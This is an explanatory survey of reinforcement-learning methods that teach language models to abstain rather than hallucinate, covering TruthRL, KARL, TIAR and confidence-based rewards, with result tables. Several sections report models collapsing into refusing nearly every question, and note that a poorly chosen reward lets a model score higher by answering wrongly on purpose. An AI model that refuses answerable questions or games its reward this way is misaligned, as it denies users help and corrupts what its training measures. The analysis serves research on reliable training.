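C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With a penalty of 1, guessing among the ten birth years loses 0.8 points on average, so the model should abstain.

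Training that rewards only correct answers can remove abstention. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Both models stopped abstaining. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of the test questions. Training raised its correct answers from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers rose more, from 44.5% to 63.0%. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao call this kind of loss of abstention the "hallucination tax".

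### Three rewards instead of two

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the penalty of 1 directly in GRPO. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They compared this three-level reward with a two-level one that gives −1 to both abstentions and errors.

The table shows the advantages in three groups of four answers, calculated from the GRPO formula.

| Group | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Error |
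|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstentions, 2 errors | Two-level | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Three-level | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 errors | Two-level | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Three-level | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 1 error | Two-level | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Three-level | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

In the first group, the two-level reward gives all four answers the same score, so the model learns nothing. The three-level reward makes the abstentions more likely and the errors less likely.

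However, an abstention has a positive advantage only when errors outnumber correct answers in the group, and a negative one when correct answers outnumber errors. The group therefore gives a rough estimate of whether the model is above or below the 50% threshold. Wei and colleagues say abstention is penalized in any group that contains a correct answer, but the second group in the table is an exception.

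### Errors fell, and so did some correct answers

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three others. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The baselines included two methods designed to teach abstention:

- **R-Tuning** finds the training questions that the model gets wrong in all 256 attempts, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and then uses SFT.
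- **RLKF** (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback) trains the model to prefer abstaining on questions that it does not seem to know.

Another baseline, rejection sampling fine-tuning, used the same division of questions as R-Tuning, but the model imitated its own reasoning. The results without retrieval, averaged over the four benchmarks, were:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
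|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 31.7% | 56.8% | 11.5% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 16.5% | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| GRPO, two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
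| GRPO, three-level reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the three-level reward, Llama's wrong answers fell by almost 33 points and its correct answers by only one point. When it answered, it was right about 60% of the time, up from 38%. Qwen also improved, but its accuracy fell more, by 4 points from 23%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, Qwen's accuracy fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

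Qwen gave slightly fewer wrong answers when trained with R-Tuning than with TruthRL, but only about half as many correct ones. Like any form of SFT, R-Tuning has no negative examples, so it cannot penalize an unnecessary abstention either. The comparison does not isolate the effect of negative examples, because TruthRL also trained on fresh samples throughout.

*TruthRL* reports in its abstract that hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. This result is for Llama on CRAG alone, with retrieved web pages in the prompt, where accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On average across all four benchmarks with retrieval, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, but its accuracy also fell, from 38.6% to 37.6%.

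Of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained Llama model abstained on 84.5% and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. The models trained by SFT or with the two-level reward answered nearly all of these questions wrongly.

### Offline pairs and unreliable checkers

To test whether online training was necessary, Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with DPO. If the model had failed a question in all 256 attempts, "I don't know" became the chosen answer and a wrong answer the rejected one. For the other questions, they paired correct answers with wrong ones. These are the averages with retrieval:

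| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Repeated DPO, third round | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| Repeated DPO, fourth round | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| GRPO, three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Sampling new answers for each round of DPO helped until the fourth round, which undid much of the gain. Wei and colleagues conclude that fixed data prevents the model from adapting. The rule for making pairs may also have contributed, because it counts a question as known even if the model answers it correctly only once in 256 attempts. DPO then teaches the model to prefer that lucky guess to a wrong answer, and never to abstain on that question. The three-level reward would favour abstaining.

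The choice of checker mattered even more. When training on CRAG used a simple rule-based check instead of a language model to judge answers, the trained model learned to abstain on almost every question. Wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the reported scores imply that correct answers fell to zero.

A checker that rejects correct answers could cause this. If it accepts only 40% of them, perhaps because the rest are worded differently from the reference, a model that is always right averages $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ points by answering and would score higher by abstaining. Under a two-level reward, the same checker would slow learning but would not make abstaining the best policy.

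Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG. If this reward is $r$, answering pays only when $p$ exceeds $(1+r)/2$. Raising $r$ from −0.5 to 0.5 therefore raises the threshold from 25% to 75%:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

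They prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining, which gives the best result when the score is correct answers minus wrong ones. If the score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest.

### Collapse into refusal

A model that abstains too often can become unable to recover, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all abstentions.

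Gao and colleagues saw this happen with the three-level reward on Natural Questions. With batches of 64 questions, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still dropped early in training. They found that sampled groups containing only errors and abstentions greatly outnumbered those containing both an abstention and a correct answer. When a group has only errors and abstentions, rewarding abstentions above errors pushes the model towards abstaining. The model therefore learned to abstain before it had learned to answer the questions it was capable of answering, a failure that Gao and colleagues call the "abstention trap".

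One might expect the penalty for diverging from the reference model to pull the model back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that it can fail to do so. They represent the decision to answer by a single number $v$, so that the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$. Let $m = q - L(1-q)$ be the average score for answering a question that the model gets right with probability $q$. The reward and the penalty together change $v$ in proportion to

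$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the value in the reference model. The term $m$ pushes towards the higher score, and $-\beta(v-v_0)$ pulls back towards the reference model. Both are multiplied by $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model stops answering, the push and the pull fade together.

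This would do no harm if the model learned a separate $v$ for every question, because only questions below the threshold would move towards abstention. Real models use the same parameters for many questions. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and loses 4.5 points for each error. The threshold is then 82%, so the model should answer the first half and abstain on the second. Answering gains 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, an average loss of nearly 1.5. If the parameters mostly control how often the model answers in general, training pushes the model to abstain on both halves. With a penalty of 1, the same model gains 0.1 points on average by answering everything, so training no longer pushes it towards abstaining in general.

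In this analysis, the model therefore collapses only if answering every question loses points on average. The average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so the collapse looks like progress on the training curve.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of trivia questions that they built to meet this condition. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When made to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the drop.

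In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model was also answering almost no questions within ten steps. It continued this way for about 6,000 steps before it began answering many of them again.

### When the size of the penalty disappears

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A correct answer among seven abstentions gets about +2.6. Once most responses are abstentions, training therefore favors answering whenever the model would be right more than 50% of the time, whatever penalty the developer chose. With a penalty of 4.5, training would encourage the model to answer questions that it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, even though it should decline them.

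The same division can give a tiny reward for abstaining a large effect. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention a fixed amount. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, the model abstained 99.9% of the time and answered nothing correctly. Without the reward for abstaining, the trained model was right 49.3% of the time.

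In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.6 even if its reward is only 0.05. Early in training, a model that has not yet learned to search will produce many such groups. Refusing is also much easier to learn than searching successfully, which takes several steps.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions. They trained two small models, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one:

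| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The pattern fits the condition for collapse. Without the option to abstain, the untrained Granite model was right 46.8% of the time, so answering everything would earn it −0.06 points on average. It abstained on most questions as soon as abstaining earned more than that. The Qwen model, which never collapsed, was right 67.5% of the time and could earn 0.35 by always answering, more than the highest reward for abstaining in the table. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the jump from 7% to 78% is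 too large to be chance.

When abstaining earned −0.5, neither model abstained. A random guess among four options also earns −0.5 on average, so even a model with no knowledge of the question gains nothing by abstaining.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by never learning to abstain. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, and its abstention rate was zero after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues then used SFT to teach it to say "I don't know" on a random 30% of the training questions. After further reinforcement learning, with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

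### Repairs

Gao and colleagues' fix, called KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of answers sampled for a question. If at least one answer is correct, the question counts as known, and abstentions get −1 like wrong answers. If none is correct, abstentions get +1. To avoid the trap, half the questions in the first stage of training use the ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For those questions, a group with no correct answer has no effect on training. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

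They trained both models on Natural Questions and compared KARL with their own runs of the earlier methods:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| RLKF | 28.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 43.2% |
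| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL was the only one of these methods to reduce errors and raise accuracy on both models by a clear margin. But it gave more wrong answers than the three-level reward, especially with Qwen. KARL ranks first on both models by the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use. If each correct answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, KARL leads on Llama by 26.0 to 23.4 but loses on Qwen by 2.1 to 6.8.

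The extra errors may arise because KARL counts a question as known if even one attempt in a group is correct. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time will get at least one correct answer in 57% of groups of eight attempts. In those groups, abstaining gets no more reward than a wrong guess.

The model also has to keep abstaining sometimes during the first stage. When Gao and colleagues used the ordinary reward throughout that stage, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behaviour because there were no abstentions left to reward.

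Zhang and colleagues instead estimated in advance how often their search model would answer each training question correctly, and gave larger rewards for abstaining on questions with lower success rates. In their best setting, the reward for abstaining on a question with success rate $p$ starts at $1 - p^{0.2}$, which is 0.45 for a success rate of 5% and 0.13 for 50%. The reward then falls if the model abstains more than expected across the batch, and rises if it abstains less.

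For a model that had first learned to search through SFT, the averages on three benchmarks were:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted to the question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The adjusted reward and the fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same share of wrong answers, but the adjusted reward kept accuracy four points higher. It also avoided collapse in a model that had not gone through SFT first. In that model, wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 29.5% and correct answers from 49.3% to 45.9%.

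Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data, a common way to restore refusals, but the results were erratic. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model without prior SFT abstained on 52.2% of the test questions and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The model with prior SFT abstained on only 1.8%.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the three-level reward but afterwards adjusted the advantage of each abstention by adding $1 - 2\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. For the earlier group with one correct answer, one abstention and two errors, this raises the abstention's advantage from 0.30 to about 0.63. With two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the advantage falls from −0.30 to about −0.63. The adjustment increases the size of the advantage without changing its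 sign, so it does not address the abstention trap.

The gains were small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer, TIAR beat the three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets, but its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the three-level reward. Each result comes from a single training run, so a lead on 17 datasets could easily be due to chance.

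Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, rewards honest confidence. The developer sets a threshold afterwards, and the system abstains whenever the reported confidence is below it. Training cannot drive the model into silence, since it always answers.

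The reward for correctness, $\alpha$, has to be large enough that the model doesn't score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time when it tries. With $\alpha = 0$, trying and reporting a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.76 on average, but answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0 earns 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the experiments, trying earns 1.56 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1.

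On the mixture that had caused the collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small probe measured confidence from the model's internal activity, so the experiment does not show that a model would state its confidence reliably in words.

Che and colleagues also consider why TruthRL did not collapse. Its penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, so GRPO's tendency to hide the size of the penalty makes no difference. They add that questions with retrieved documents may be easy enough that a model gains points by answering all of them. This is plausible for Llama on CRAG with retrieval, where the two-level reward produced 60.3% correct answers. Without retrieval the figure was 42.8%, too low for answering everything to gain points, yet TruthRL still kept most of Llama's accuracy. Collapse is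 therefore possible when answering everything loses points, but not guaranteed at such a small penalty.

### Fewer false answers without more knowledge

In the tests without retrieval, TruthRL made Llama more reliable by replacing most of its wrong answers with "I don't know". Llama's share of correct answers stayed almost the same, so the training did not make it more knowledgeable.

Llama already had some information about its own uncertainty. Before any training, Wei and colleagues sampled several answers to each CRAG question and took the most common one. Drawing more samples per question led to more correct answers, more abstentions and fewer errors. Training seems to have taught the model to act on that uncertainty in a single answer. The accuracy gains with retrieval probably come from better use of the documents in the prompt.

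Like training with a yes-or-no verifier, this method cannot correct an error that the model repeats in every attempt, because the group then contains no "I don't know" to reinforce.

### From short questions to conversation

Abstention carries over to other kinds of question, including some the model could answer correctly. After training on CRAG, Llama's wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly. R-Tuning, by contrast, made the model abstain on 91.3% of these problems, although it had answered 83.0% of them correctly before training.

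The three-level reward can also make a model too cautious on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on factual questions and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that require little factual knowledge. The three-level reward raised Llama's abstention rate from 2.1% to 28.1% and lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, Llama abstained on 11.3% of the tasks and its accuracy fell only to 62.5%.

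Wei and colleagues told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and Jha and colleagues gave a similar instruction. Users rarely do this in ordinary conversation, and a model that abstains when instructed to may still guess when nobody has mentioned the option. To find out, researchers still need to ask the trained model the same questions with and without the instruction, in the middle of a longer exchange, and count correct answers, errors and abstentions each time.

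Pan and colleagues tested only single questions, but they note that an assistant in conversation can also ask for clarification or give a partial answer. For example, a model may be able to give an obscure composer's nationality but not her birth year. The most useful reply to a question about her gives the nationality and admits that the birth year is missing. A reward that classes whole answers as correct, wrong or abstaining doesn't clearly cover that reply, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to long or open-ended answers. Rewards that check each claim separately, as in the previous section, can give credit for the nationality, but they need another rule to distinguish admitting that the birth year is missing from simply leaving it out.
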